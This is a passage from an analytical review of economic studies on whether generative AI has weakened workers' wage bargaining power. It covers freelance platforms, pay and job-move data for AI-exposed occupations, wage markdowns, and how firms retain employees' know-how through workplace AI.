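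The trend over time fits commoditization somewhat better. Siddiq and Zhang cite a 2023 study by Kokkodis and Ransbotham in which clients first tried cheaper, lower-rated freelancers and moved to better-rated ones after bad results. If clients were now choosing cheap freelancers by mistake, many should have learned from it, and the shift toward those freelancers should have faded. Instead, it was largest in the final year. However, new clients kept arriving and may have made the same mistake, and Siddiq and Zhang could not follow individual clients from one hire to the next.

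*Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, by Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, shows in theory that AI can either increase or reduce an evaluator's mistakes in hiring, depending on whether it changes experts' applications more than other people's. For example, an excellent programmer who writes badly might benefit from help with a proposal. According to Siddiq and Zhang's summary of Cowgill and colleagues' experiments, however, AI made cover letters look better and narrowed the difference between those of more and less expert applicants, which made screening less accurate.

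The two explanations predict different results for finished work. If cheaper freelancers with AI are as good as more expensive ones, clients who hire them should be as satisfied as before and should rarely need to have the work redone. If clients cannot tell which freelancers are good, more jobs should fail. Both explanations may be true, since AI can improve a weak freelancer's work and also hide its remaining flaws.

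### From freelancers to employees

Replacing an employee is slow and expensive, but a client who loses a freelancer can hire someone else the same day. Galdin told Dartmouth Tuck that employers on Freelancer.com receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. Freelancers therefore had less hold-up power than employees even before AI arrived, and their clients can act immediately when they change their minds about what skill is worth.

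Freelancers do different work from employees, too. Hui and colleagues note that freelance jobs are usually single, separate tasks, whereas an employee does a bundle of tasks and her employer has more reason to look for skill. AI that writes good articles can replace a freelance copywriter, but only part of the job of a marketing manager who also deals with clients and supervises staff. Employment contracts are also slow to change. In Denmark, where most employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbots, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* rules out an effect on employees' earnings of more than 2 per cent two years after ChatGPT's release.

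UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI*, a summary of Siddiq and Zhang's study, suggests that the findings probably extend to employees, citing staff cuts at Amazon, Salesforce and JPMorgan Chase. Those cuts are better evidence of automation than of commoditization. Siddiq and Zhang say only that a similar effect could emerge in ordinary employment, where firms also rely on credentials and references to choose staff.

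Findings about freelancers would apply more directly to employees if firms began to split jobs into tasks and hire freelancers on platforms to do them. An employee's bargaining position would then depend partly on what freelancers using AI charge for the same tasks. Stevens's figures suggest that this had not happened by 2025, at least among Ramp's customers, who were buying less freelance work than before.

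## What has happened to pay in occupations exposed to AI

Employers rarely cut salaries, so pay can fall much faster for freelancers than for employees. If AI has weakened skilled employees' bargaining position, the first sign should be smaller pay rises than other workers get. Several studies from 2026 find such a gap, often of a few per cent since late 2022. Others find almost no change, or find that employers now offer more for exposed work. The studies mostly measure different things, and none clearly separates the effect of AI from the effects of other changes since the pandemic.

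### Smaller rises where people use AI most

The most widely reported result comes from *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo. It uses official figures on average pay in 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025. It measures AI use with the Anthropic Economic Index, which estimates the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Anthropic's model, Claude, and counts an occupation as highly exposed if that share is at least half. The paper compares the change in pay after 2022 in highly exposed occupations with the change in the others, a method called difference-in-differences.

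After inflation, pay in the exposed occupations grew about 6.7 percentage points more slowly. Edlich and Slok found no significant effect on employment, but their estimate was imprecise, consistent with anything from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about a tenth. They infer that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding pay down rather than by cutting staff. They had no data on output or profits, so they could not check whether the firms had gained anything.

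Only 11 of the 321 occupations were highly exposed, and almost half of the workers in those 11 were customer service representatives. Most lawyers, accountants and software developers were therefore in the comparison group. The paper's appendix lists each occupation's changes between 2022 and 2024.

| Occupation | Share of tasks done with Claude | Change in real pay | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
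| Computer programmers | 75% | −6.1% | −17.2% |
| Customer service representatives | 70% | +2.6% | −5.3% |
| Financial and investment analysts | 57% | −0.2% | +16.9% |
| Interpreters and translators | 43% | −2.0% | +2.3% |
| Accountants and auditors | 35% | +0.4% | +3.3% |
| Software developers | 29% | +1.3% | +7.8% |
| Writers and authors | 25% | −12.7% | −11.5% |
| Lawyers | 17% | +4.0% | +5.7% |

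Real pay rose in four of the eleven highly exposed occupations. On a simple average, it fell 0.9 per cent across the eleven but rose 0.4 per cent across all 321 occupations.

The 6.7-point gap is probably too large. When Edlich and Slok moved the threshold for high exposure from 50 per cent of tasks to 40 or 60, the gap shrank to less than 2 per cent, and at 60 it was not statistically significant. They call the result robust, but it is hard to see why the middle threshold would give more than three times the gap of a looser or stricter one.

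One possible explanation is that the 6.7 points are the gap between an occupation that uses Claude for all its tasks and one that uses it for none. The paper reports an estimate for blue-collar jobs, which could not be calculated with the 50 per cent threshold because no blue-collar job reaches it. If the main estimate works the same way, a typical highly exposed occupation, which uses Claude for 63 per cent of its tasks, fell about 3 points behind the average occupation, which uses it for 17 per cent.

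CNBC's coverage of the study, summarized in Chinese in 凤凰网's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), includes doubts from Ben Zipperer, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. He thinks AI may well reduce demand for some jobs and lower their pay, but that the study's sample is too small to show it. He also points out that a pay gap can open between two groups without either earning less than before. If AI makes software cheaper to develop, for example, companies may spend the savings elsewhere and bid up pay for workers other than programmers.

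### What a year of schooling is worth

In most early experiments, AI narrowed the gap in output between stronger and weaker workers. If employers have been paying for knowledge that AI now supplies, the gap in pay between more and less educated colleagues should narrow too. Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, tested this with about 656,000 reports of hourly pay from a large US government household survey, from 2018 to June 2026. They compared occupations in the most exposed quarter, such as lawyers, financial managers and software developers, with those in the least exposed quarter, such as truck drivers and waiters.

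Before ChatGPT's release, each extra year of schooling was associated with about 7.5 per cent more pay in exposed occupations and 1.7 per cent more in others. Afterwards, the figure for exposed occupations fell to about 6.9 per cent, while the figure for others did not change. For two colleagues in an exposed occupation whose schooling differs by four years, the pay gap shrank from about 35 per cent to about 32. The fall began in the first year after the release. The researchers found no similar change when they ran the same test using the pandemic as the dividing point, and leaving out the technology sector made little difference to the results.

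They also estimate that a graduate with 15 years' experience in an exposed occupation earned about 3 per cent less than if pay there had kept pace with pay in the least exposed occupations. This figure is less reliable than the one for schooling, because it depends on comparing lawyers with truck drivers and waiters. Real pay rose in some low-paid service jobs between 2022 and 2024, by 6.8 per cent for hotel desk clerks and 5.1 per cent for restaurant hosts, according to Edlich and Slok's appendix.

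The fall in the value of schooling does not necessarily mean that employers gained bargaining power. Levy Yeyati and colleagues assume that any wage markdown is the same at every education level within an occupation. In their model, schooling raises wages less because AI makes textbook knowledge less scarce, which would happen even if employers competed fully for staff.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues report that Absawy, using the same survey in a 2026 working paper, found that the premium for education rose. The disagreement may come partly from how the survey records high pay. Until April 2023, it listed anyone who earned more than $2,884.61 a week as earning exactly that amount. It then began recording such people at the average for the top 3 per cent of earners, so their recorded pay jumped even if their actual pay had not changed. The change affects about 11.5 per cent of the reports from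 exposed occupations and 0.7 per cent of those from the least exposed.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues assume these people earn at least the cap and estimate statistically how much more they earn. When they instead treated the newly recorded amounts as actual pay, the fall in the value of schooling was smaller in the later years. Their result therefore depends partly on assumptions about the pay of the best-paid professionals, which the survey does not report exactly.

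*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about education, on weaker evidence. It matches nearly 5 million job adverts from 2018 to 2024 to the city's neighbourhoods. Five language models rated how exposed each occupation was to AI, and each neighbourhood's score came from the jobs that employers there advertised in 2018. After ChatGPT's release, advertised pay in a neighbourhood one standard deviation more exposed was about 13 to 14 per cent lower than it otherwise would have been. Only two of 500 random shuffles of the scores among neighbourhoods gave a larger effect.

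Across the whole period, exposure was associated with higher pay where employers asked for little education and lower pay where they asked for a master's degree or more. He and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that this pattern strengthened after ChatGPT's release (p = 0.18). They compare neighbourhoods rather than workers, so a neighbourhood's average pay could also fall because its best-paying employers stopped advertising jobs.

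The timing also fits poorly with AI as the cause. Pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods peaked in 2021, when the government was tightening rules for technology companies, although controlling for this did not shrink the estimate. The gap was about 17.5 per cent in 2023 and about 10 per cent in 2024, when it was no longer statistically significant. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and Chinese chatbots opened to the public only during 2023, so an effect of AI should have grown in 2024.

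### Payroll records and the Danish registers

Pay changes are smaller in employers' payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for many American firms. Its main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026.

Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent after November 2022 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, while it grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. The number of young workers in the exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

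Base pay, by contrast, followed nearly the same path whatever the worker's age or the occupation's exposure to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may take over expert tasks in some jobs and routine tasks in others, so that the effects on pay cancel out, or that pay may be slow to adjust.

The ADP figures leave out bonuses, commissions, overtime and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs. An employer that wanted to pay less without cutting salaries could reduce these first, for instance by making bonus targets harder to meet.

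In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys about chatbot use to official records of earnings and hours. They found that chatbots had spread widely and changed people's tasks, but not their earnings or hours. The first version, from 2025, ruled out average effects on earnings of more than 1 per cent, as Levy Yeyati and colleagues note. The March 2026 revision, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, rules out effects above 2 per cent two years after ChatGPT's release.

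This is the most precise evidence that AI had changed pay very little on average up to late 2024, before agents could do much of a professional's work. But an average can hide opposite changes, such as gains for mid-career workers and losses for beginners. Comparing people who use chatbots with people who do not may also miss the effect that matters most for bargaining. If a firm can replace anyone in a department more easily because the replacement would have AI, its fallback V improves against everyone there, including those who never use a chatbot.

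Economy-wide data are even less likely to reveal an effect. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company’s AI*, cites a July 2026 review that found little sign of economy-wide falls in pay in most datasets. This is compatible with the Apollo result, because the highly exposed occupations employ about 3.7 per cent of American workers, and a 6.7 per cent loss of pay for all of them would lower average pay by about a quarter of 1 per cent.

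### New hires and existing staff

Pay in job adverts seems to contradict the idea that exposed work is losing value. Tech Times UK's *AI Is Cutting Jobs While AI-Exposed Pay Rises* (2026) reports that the research arm of the job site Indeed found a rise of about 46 per cent in advertised pay in the most exposed American occupations since the start of 2021. Advertised pay rose 41 per cent in moderately exposed occupations, 25 per cent in the least exposed, and 39 per cent overall.

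Much of this difference could come from a change in the mix of jobs that employers advertise. Suppose half of a field's adverts are for junior posts at $60,000 and half are for senior posts at $100,000, for an average of $80,000. If junior posts shrink to a third of the adverts, the average rises to about $87,000, even though no post pays more than before.

Indeed's researchers found that, after allowing for changes in the mix of jobs, advertised pay in exposed work had risen 5.7 per cent relative to other work since ChatGPT's release. Comparing adverts with the same job title reduced the gain to 4.7 per cent. When they also allowed for the experience that employers asked for, it fell to 2.4 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. Advertised pay for exposed work has probably not fallen behind, but the evidence that it has pulled ahead is weak.

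People who stay in a job may fare differently from those who change jobs. In the ADP records, real base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed occupations for both younger and older employees who stayed with the same firm. Starting pay rose slightly faster in exposed occupations for older new hires and showed no clear pattern for younger ones.

An Indeed survey fits this pattern. People Matters' *New AI hires earn more while existing employees see little pay growth* reports that most employers said they offered higher salaries to people with AI skills, but more than half of employees in exposed roles said their earnings had stayed flat or fallen over the past year. Self-reported pay is less reliable than payroll records, and flat pay is common in ordinary years too.

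If new recruits are paid better than existing staff, AI may have raised some workers' outside options without raising their pay. In the bargaining formula, a better outside option U raises the wage at once, but in practice an employee has to find a better offer and use it to negotiate, and many never ask for more. An employer can then pay recruits the market rate and existing staff less.

Advertised pay has also risen faster for salaried jobs than for hourly ones, by 2.9 per cent compared with 1.7 per cent between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026 (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026). The difference held in nearly all high-paid white-collar sectors. Contractors and freelancers are more likely to work by the hour, so this is consistent with the loss of bargaining power on freelance platforms, though many hourly jobs have little to do with AI. Both rises were small, and annual growth in advertised pay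 overall was 2.3 per cent in March 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Labor Market Trends* (2026).

### Which jobs count as exposed

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies classify different occupations as exposed. Levy Yeyati and colleagues, who use an index of the abilities that each job requires, count lawyers as exposed. Edlich and Slok put them in the comparison group because people had used Claude for only 17 per cent of lawyers' tasks. If AI lowered lawyers' pay, the measured pay gap between the two groups would grow in the first study and shrink in the second. Across occupations, the Claude-based measure correlates at only 0.55 to 0.65 with the four other measures that Edlich and Slok examined.

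Exposure to AI also differs from actual use. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,000 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026. By the end of 2025, between 35 and 40 per cent used generative AI at work. Use was higher in more exposed occupations, but managers used it more than their exposure would suggest, and office and administrative staff used it less than theirs would suggest. Hartley and colleagues found no significant effect of exposure on job adverts or layoffs.

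Neither exposure to AI nor actual use of it is clearly the better measure for studying bargaining power. An employer can threaten to use AI that nobody in the firm has tried, so exposure may matter even where use is low. But the threat is more credible where people already do the work with AI.

Jobs also change while researchers are measuring them. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* examined 9.4 million American job adverts and found that the average AI exposure of advertised work rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023, about half of the decline came from employers advertising fewer exposed jobs and about 40 per cent from changes to the tasks within similar jobs. Programmers' average pay in 2025 is therefore partly pay for different work than programmers did in 2022.

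### What else happened after 2021

The effects of ChatGPT are hard to isolate because other things were changing when it appeared. American interest rates had been rising since March 2022, technology companies were reversing a hiring boom, and many professionals had begun to work from home. The last two changes affected knowledge workers more than most people, while changes in interest rates usually matter most in work such as construction, which is little exposed to AI. The main objection to blaming ChatGPT is in the title of a 2026 paper, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*.

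Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations for the shortfall of young workers in exposed jobs. At firms with records back to 2018, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen about 18 per cent behind that in the least exposed fifth.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in young workers' employment |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9% |
| How sensitive each occupation is to interest rates | −17.8% |
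| How much of the work people can do from home | −15.2% |
| The share of workers with a degree | −9.1% |

Leaving out computer occupations or technology firms also made little difference, so over-hiring by technology companies cannot be the main cause. The interest-rate test is weaker than it looks, because its measure of sensitivity comes from earlier rate changes, which mainly affected industries that make goods. Allowing for education halved the gap, but this may be because the pandemic harmed students' education or because AI mainly replaces what people learn at university.

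Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. By November 2022, their lead over other occupations had returned to its 2018–2019 level, and it then kept falling for more than three years, so a return to normal does not explain the whole decline. In a separate comparison, however, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations from 2022 to 2024 was about 2 per cent in a large government survey and 13 per cent in the ADP records. ADP's clients may not be typical.

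These tests all concern employment. Nobody has published an equally thorough set for pay, where some rival explanations may matter more. For instance, people may accept smaller raises in return for working from home, which professionals can do more often than waiters. Zipperer notes that a cooling job market for programmers would also hold down their pay, whether or not AI caused the cooling.

Daron Acemoglu, who has studied automation for decades, goes further than Zipperer. He sees no convincing evidence yet that AI has significantly affected pay in any industry or group, according to 凤凰网, partly because many occupations still make little use of specialized AI tools. He does see growing evidence of an effect on entry-level jobs. He also expects that AI may eventually reduce pay more than employment in the United States, where people change jobs often and the safety net is thin.

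### Why the labour share does not settle it

American workers received 52.8 per cent of output in the nonfarm business sector in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to official figures reported by 凤凰网. Real wages and salaries were 0.4 per cent lower in June 2026 than a year earlier.

The labour share had been falling for decades before generative AI existed, though the figure is also consistent with AI helping employers keep more of what workers produce. Edlich and Slok estimate that slower pay growth costs workers in highly exposed occupations $28 billion a year. In an economy of around $30 trillion, that would lower the labour share by about a tenth of a percentage point, far too little to stand out in the national figure.

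The labour share can also fall for reasons unrelated to bargaining. If a larger part of output comes from chip makers and data centres, which need few workers for each dollar they earn, the national share falls even if lawyers and programmers keep the same share of what they produce. Even where bargaining is involved, a falling share need not mean lower pay, since workers' output can grow faster than their wages. A better test would track pay and output together within the firms that use AI most.

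### Who is losing

Edlich and Slok found the largest pay loss, 10.7 per cent, in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, and no significant loss in the highest-paid quarter. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found larger losses for people with more schooling. Both results can hold because Edlich and Slok compare occupations, while Levy Yeyati and colleagues compare workers within the same occupation. For example, data entry clerks' pay could fall relative to hotel receptionists' pay while lawyers with more schooling lose part of their pay advantage over other lawyers.

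The loss among low-paid occupations may have less to do with AI than it seems. The exposed ones probably include data entry and customer service, where real pay rose by about 3 per cent between 2022 and 2024. Pay in these jobs fell behind mainly because wages rose faster in other low-paid work, such as hotel reception.

The findings on experience are more similar than they first appear. The Dallas Fed's *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* (2026) reports that pay has risen in exposed industries, especially for experienced workers, and that entry-level workers have done worst. Job adverts on Indeed also show the largest gains for senior posts, though most of the differences are not statistically significant.

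Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that an extra year of experience became more valuable early in a career and less valuable after about 18 years. As a result, beginners fell further behind colleagues in mid-career. The study's estimates imply roughly the following for a graduate in an exposed occupation, compared with what she would have earned if pay there had kept pace with the least exposed occupations.

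| Years of experience | Change in pay |
|---|---|
| 3 | −5% |
| 18 | −3% |
| 35 | −5% |

People in mid-career lost least, perhaps because they have judgement that AI does not supply and fewer habits tied to older ways of working. The figures for people at the start and end of their careers depend on the shape of the curve the researchers fitted. Other curves also showed experience gaining value early in a career and losing it late, but the age at which this changed varied.

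Young workers' largest loss may not appear in pay data, because the data leave out people whom firms never hired. If firms now hire only the strongest applicants, average starting pay can hold steady even though a typical graduate is less likely to get the job and has less bargaining power if she does.

Data on the highest earners' pay are poor. The household survey does not disclose their exact pay, the ADP records leave out bonuses and shares, and occupational averages combine a firm's partners with its new recruits. Edlich and Slok's finding that the best-paid occupations had no significant loss of pay is therefore weak evidence about the most sought-after lawyers and engineers, who had the most premium pay to lose.

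## Whether exposed workers find it harder to leave

A worker can bargain harder for a raise if her employer believes she might leave. Job moves between employers are therefore a more direct test of exposed workers' bargaining power than pay. Azar and colleagues found that both pay and job moves fell in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release.

### Pay and job moves since ChatGPT

The study covers American industries that rely on knowledge work, such as finance, information and professional services. It measures exposure as the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could do or speed up, and compares occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure with those at the 10th.

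The researchers used official figures on median hourly pay from 2018 to 2025 to compare occupations within the same industry and year. They also used data from the company Revelio, which include job adverts and job histories from online CVs and professional profiles up to June 2026, to compare occupations within the same firm and year. If a bank froze pay for all its staff in 2024, the freeze would not count as an effect of AI, but the estimate would pick up a fall in what the bank offered new analysts relative to new security guards. The researchers also allowed for local conditions and for how easily people could do each job from home.

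| | Change in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| Median hourly pay in 2025 (official figures) | −4.9% |
| Pay in job adverts in 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting pay in 2026 | −10.8% |
| Share of workers moving to another job each year | −2.8 percentage points |
| Share leaving each year without a new job within 90 days | −0.2 points (not significant) |

Advertised pay and starting pay should fall faster than the pay of all employed workers, because employers can lower an offer more easily than an existing salary. The gap in starting pay widened from about 4 per cent in 2023 to about 11 per cent in 2026. Differences in new recruits' sex, race, education and experience explain very little of it.

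Before ChatGPT, nearly 10 workers in 100 moved to another job each year. A fall of 2.8 points would reduce that to about 7, so the average time between moves would rise from about 10 years to more than 14.

Azar and colleagues found no significant change in employment, but the official figures are too imprecise to rule one out. They estimate a relative fall of about 11 per cent, with a margin of error from a fall of more than a quarter to a rise of about a tenth. The better evidence that workers kept their jobs is that they were no more likely to leave without finding another.

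People normally leave more often when their pay falls behind. If they leave less often instead, other employers' offers have probably got worse too. That would be evidence against the hopeful reply that AI also makes it easier for rival firms to hire exposed workers. If analysts could get up to speed at a new firm in days, and rival firms were taking advantage of this, analysts should be moving more. But AI may still make each hire easier for rival firms, even if they want fewer people.

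### From leaving rates to a markdown

The separation elasticity is the percentage change in the rate at which workers leave when pay rises by 1 per cent. Azar and colleagues estimate it at −2.27 on average. At that average, a firm that loses 15 of its 100 workers a year would lose about 18 after a 10 per cent pay cut.

They could not simply compare pay with departures, because a firm that is losing people may raise pay to keep them. Instead, they predicted a firm's advertised pay in one set of occupations from how well it paid in a different set. A firm that pays accountants well probably pays programmers well too, for reasons unrelated to how many programmers are leaving.

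They converted the elasticity into a wage markdown using a standard approximation from the economist Alan Manning. When a worker leaves one firm for better pay, another firm gains a recruit, so in a stable labour market pay should affect recruitment about as strongly as it affects departures. The elasticity of labour supply to the firm is then twice 2.27, or 4.54. The markdown is 1 divided by 4.54, or 22 per cent of the wage, so a worker who adds 100 to revenue would earn about 82.

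After ChatGPT's release, pay had less influence on whether people left. For a worker of average exposure, 10 per cent higher pay reduced the chance of leaving in a given year by about 1.8 percentage points before the release and about 0.9 afterwards. The next table gives the absolute values of the elasticities and the markdowns they imply for five levels of exposure. The last column shows how much pay would fall if the markdown changed and output per worker did not.

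| Average exposure | Elasticity before | Elasticity after | Markdown before | Markdown after | Implied change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 1.87 | 1.36 | 27% | 37% | −7% |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.32 | 25% | 38% | −9% |
| 0.57 | 2.29 | 1.44 | 22% | 35% | −10% |
| 0.65 | 2.65 | 1.62 | 19% | 31% | −9% |
| 0.84 | 5.16 | 2.95 | 10% | 17% | −6% |

The most exposed workers used to be by far the most willing to leave over pay. Much of that difference has disappeared, but they still respond more to pay than the least exposed workers did before ChatGPT, so it would be an exaggeration to call them trapped.

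Azar and colleagues stress that the markdown grew most in proportion for the most exposed group, by 75 per cent compared with 38 per cent for the least exposed. In percentage points, though, it grew least for the most exposed group, by about 7 points compared with 10. The rise in markdowns alone would therefore have cut the least exposed workers' pay slightly more than the most exposed workers' pay, but the most exposed workers' pay fell relative to the others'. Something else must have caused that fall, and weaker demand for their work is the obvious candidate.

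The elasticity also fell at every level of exposure, which suggests that a general slowdown in hiring was part of the cause. Azar and colleagues call the markdowns illustrative. Manning's approximation assumes recruitment and departures are in balance, which is doubtful for years when hiring slowed. The calculation also leaves out bargaining and the possibility that firms pay more to encourage effort.

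### Which side's alternatives changed

In Fukui and colleagues' formula, the elasticity of labour supply rises when pay falls because the employer's fallback (V) has improved, and drops when pay falls because the worker's outside option (U) has got worse.

| | U | V | Wage | Elasticity of labour supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 60 | 10 | 75 | 5 |
| Easier to replace the worker | 60 | 20 | 70 | 7 |
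| Harder for the worker to find another job | 50 | 10 | 70 | 3.5 |

Azar and colleagues found a lower elasticity, which fits the last row. Their estimate doesn't match the formula's elasticity exactly, because it doesn't hold firms' hiring standards fixed, but the fall in job moves also suggests a lower elasticity. On this evidence, exposed workers have lost bargaining power mainly because they have fewer other jobs to move to.

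This supports the conclusion of the argument about AI more than its reasoning. Azar and colleagues suggest that firms may need fewer people for exposed tasks, employers may have become more selective, or exposed workers may struggle to move into other kinds of work. None of these explanations requires employers to see workers as interchangeable, and greater selectivity is the opposite of what happens in Fukui and colleagues' model.

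One result fits the commoditization theory better. Starting pay in exposed jobs fell by about 6 per cent at firms with more than 250 employees and about 3 per cent at smaller ones, and under the theory, the largest firms standardize most. But large firms may also have adopted AI sooner or had higher pay to begin with.

### Junior and senior staff

Revelio gives each post a rank. Azar and colleagues divided posts into junior, mid-level and senior, and left out top executives.

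| | Junior | Mid-level | Senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in starting pay by 2026 | −7.5% | −3.2% | −1.8% (not significant) |
| Separation elasticity, whole period | −2.53 | −3.66 | −3.23 |
| Implied markdown | 20% | 14% | 15% |

Pay fell for junior staff of every age, and the largest estimated fall was among those over 40. Among mid-level staff, it fell mainly for people under 40.

These figures weaken the claim that AI is eroding the pay of skilled workers in general. The losses are clearest in the lower half of the hierarchy, which includes junior accountants and programmers but also clerks, whose work requires less training. Senior staff, who start on nearly three times as much as junior staff, may have lost nothing, though the estimate is compatible with anything from a loss of about 5 per cent to a gain of about 1 per cent.

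Senior staff of every age became less likely to leave their jobs, even though their pay held up. If they usually win raises by bringing in outside offers, fewer offers could slow their pay growth later. But their pay may have held up because they know things about clients and projects that AI does not supply, in which case their employers still have good reason to keep them happy.

### Reasons for doubt

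Starting pay, the outcome with the largest fall, is partly an estimate. Revelio calculates it from job adverts, pay that people report on websites, visa applications and a household survey, using the job's title, firm, location and rank. If that method has become less accurate for exposed jobs, some of the 10.8 per cent fall could be an artefact. Advertised pay does not have this problem and fell 8.7 per cent, so the method is unlikely to explain the whole fall, although not every employer advertises pay.

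The official figures avoid both problems, but the size of the fall in pay depends on how jobs are weighted. Azar and colleagues gave more weight to jobs whose exposure was unusual for their broad occupation, industry and suitability for remote work, to avoid simply comparing office professionals with everyone else. Pay fell by an average of 4.6 per cent after 2022 with those weights and by about 1.3 per cent without them, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

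Online profiles are also an imperfect record of job changes. Someone who loses her job may keep listing it on her profile for months, so she appears never to have left. If people in exposed jobs have become more likely to do this, the data would understate both departures and time out of work.

Exposure does not measure use, but two further results suggest that use matters. Starting pay also fell in occupations where people use Claude more, and the link between exposure and lower pay was more than twice as strong in groups where at least one worker listed generative AI skills on a profile. Workers who listed such skills started on 8 to 9 per cent more than comparable colleagues, but starting pay was a little over 1 per cent lower where ten more workers in every hundred listed them. The skills may earn a premium only while they are rare, although Azar and colleagues warn that pay may influence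 which skills people list.

The other changes since 2022 that complicate the pay studies are also the hardest problem here. Job moves had already fallen by about 1.9 percentage points in 2023, two thirds of the average fall for the whole period. Few firms had reorganized their work around AI by then, so the other changes are more likely than AI to have caused such an early fall. However, the fall is not a return to normal after a boom, because exposed workers moved about as often relative to other workers in 2022 as in 2018, 2020 and 2021.

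Azar and colleagues also tried much stricter comparisons, which remove any shock that hit a whole occupation nationally, in one city or within one firm. These compare groups with the same broad job title but a different mix of specialities. For example, two banks might both employ "financial specialists", but mostly quantitative analysts at one and mostly fraud examiners at the other. The fall in starting pay became larger, which is hard to explain by interest rates. They report these comparisons for pay but not for job moves, so the evidence that AI made exposed workers less likely to leave is weaker than the evidence that it lowered their pay.

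### Who feels able to ask for more

Workers who fear for their jobs are less likely to use the threat of leaving. The Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of American household heads in December 2024 and again a year later. The share of workers who worried about losing their own job to AI rose from 5 to 10 per cent. It rose from zero to 14 per cent among people with doctorates and from zero to 11 per cent among those with professional degrees, though few respondents are likely to have held either degree.

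Far more people expected AI to hurt others' jobs, with sixty per cent predicting layoffs or fewer workers in their industry. That belief could keep people from changing jobs, since new hires may be among the first to go if a firm cuts staff. A worker's outside option would then be worth less to her even if AI had not yet eliminated any jobs.

The survey also asked people who work and have some contact with AI whether they felt it had made them more productive.

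| "I feel more productive" | Share of these workers | Fear losing their job | Face new, unmanageable expectations | More likely to ask for a raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 47% | 6.4% | 2% | Between 1.9% and 6.4% |
| Neutral | 21% | 21.2% | 19% | 3.1% |
| Strongly agree | 6% | 6.1% | 9% | 14% |

Of the workers who felt the greatest benefit from AI, 14 per cent said they would ask for a raise, more than four times the share among neutral workers. The Boston Fed's economists think these workers may feel they have more negotiating power. But workers who felt the greatest benefit are only 6 per cent of the group, and the panel has about 1,300 members, some of whom do not work, so the 14 per cent probably represents very few people.

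Workers' impressions of their own gains may also be wrong. Even if the gains are real, an employer may refuse a raise because a replacement could use the same tool. The survey did not cover whether anyone who asked for a raise got one.

The neutral group is more than three times as large and in a worse position. Its members have more work to do and are less confident that they could refuse it. They had probably begun to use AI without getting much out of it, and about a fifth said their employers now expected more than they could manage.

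### What the ECB's chief economist said

Central bankers watch bargaining power because it affects how quickly wages follow prices. Philip Lane, chief economist of the European Central Bank (ECB), discussed AI and pay in Dublin on 13 October 2026. According to WinFuture's *EZB-Chefökonom* (2026), which drew on a Reuters report, euro-area inflation was twice the ECB's 2 per cent target, yet wage growth had not sped up in response. Lane thought one reason might be that firms were hiring few people, which left workers less able to ask for raises to make up for higher prices.

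He said that AI had not yet changed labour market trends, but that its potential to replace some kinds of worker could weaken bargaining power, slow wage growth and reduce the labour share. The iTnews headline, *AI limiting workers' wage bargaining power* (2026), was more definite than his remarks.

Lane was describing a possibility for the whole workforce, so his remarks are not evidence that skilled workers have lost power, but they do show why inflation matters to the argument. With prices rising by 4 per cent a year, a firm that offers a 2 per cent raise reduces real pay by about 2 per cent without cutting any salaries. Staff who cannot credibly threaten to leave have to accept the offer.

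Lane also said that companies were borrowing so much to build AI capacity that credit was becoming more expensive for everyone. Expensive credit usually discourages hiring, so AI could weaken the bargaining position even of workers whose jobs it cannot do.

Lane (2026) was more optimistic about technology that lets the same number of people produce more. In *AI and monetary policy*, a July speech on the website of the BIS, an organization of central banks, he said that this kind of progress raises workers' incomes, by an amount that depends on their bargaining power and on institutions.

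## Who owns the know-how, and what workers can bargain for together

A worker who has trouble finding another job still knows how to do her current one, and her employer needs that knowledge. It is much of what makes her expensive to replace. But if she works with AI, the firm can keep some of it after she leaves.

Taylor needed years of deliberate study to collect such knowledge, but office software now records much of what people do at work without anyone setting out to study them.

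### How a firm keeps what its staff know

Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, follow one piece of know-how through a customer-support department. An AI assistant drafts an unsuitable reply to a customer, and the agent replaces it with one that grants an exception for hardship. The system logs both versions. A quality team turns the agent's version into a model answer that the assistant can look up in later cases. The two replies also become training data that adjusts the AI model, and the adjustment carries over when the firm builds its next assistant.

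If the agent leaves, she still knows how to deal with such customers but loses the assistant she helped to improve. The firm keeps the assistant, so its fallback V has risen while her outside option U is unchanged.

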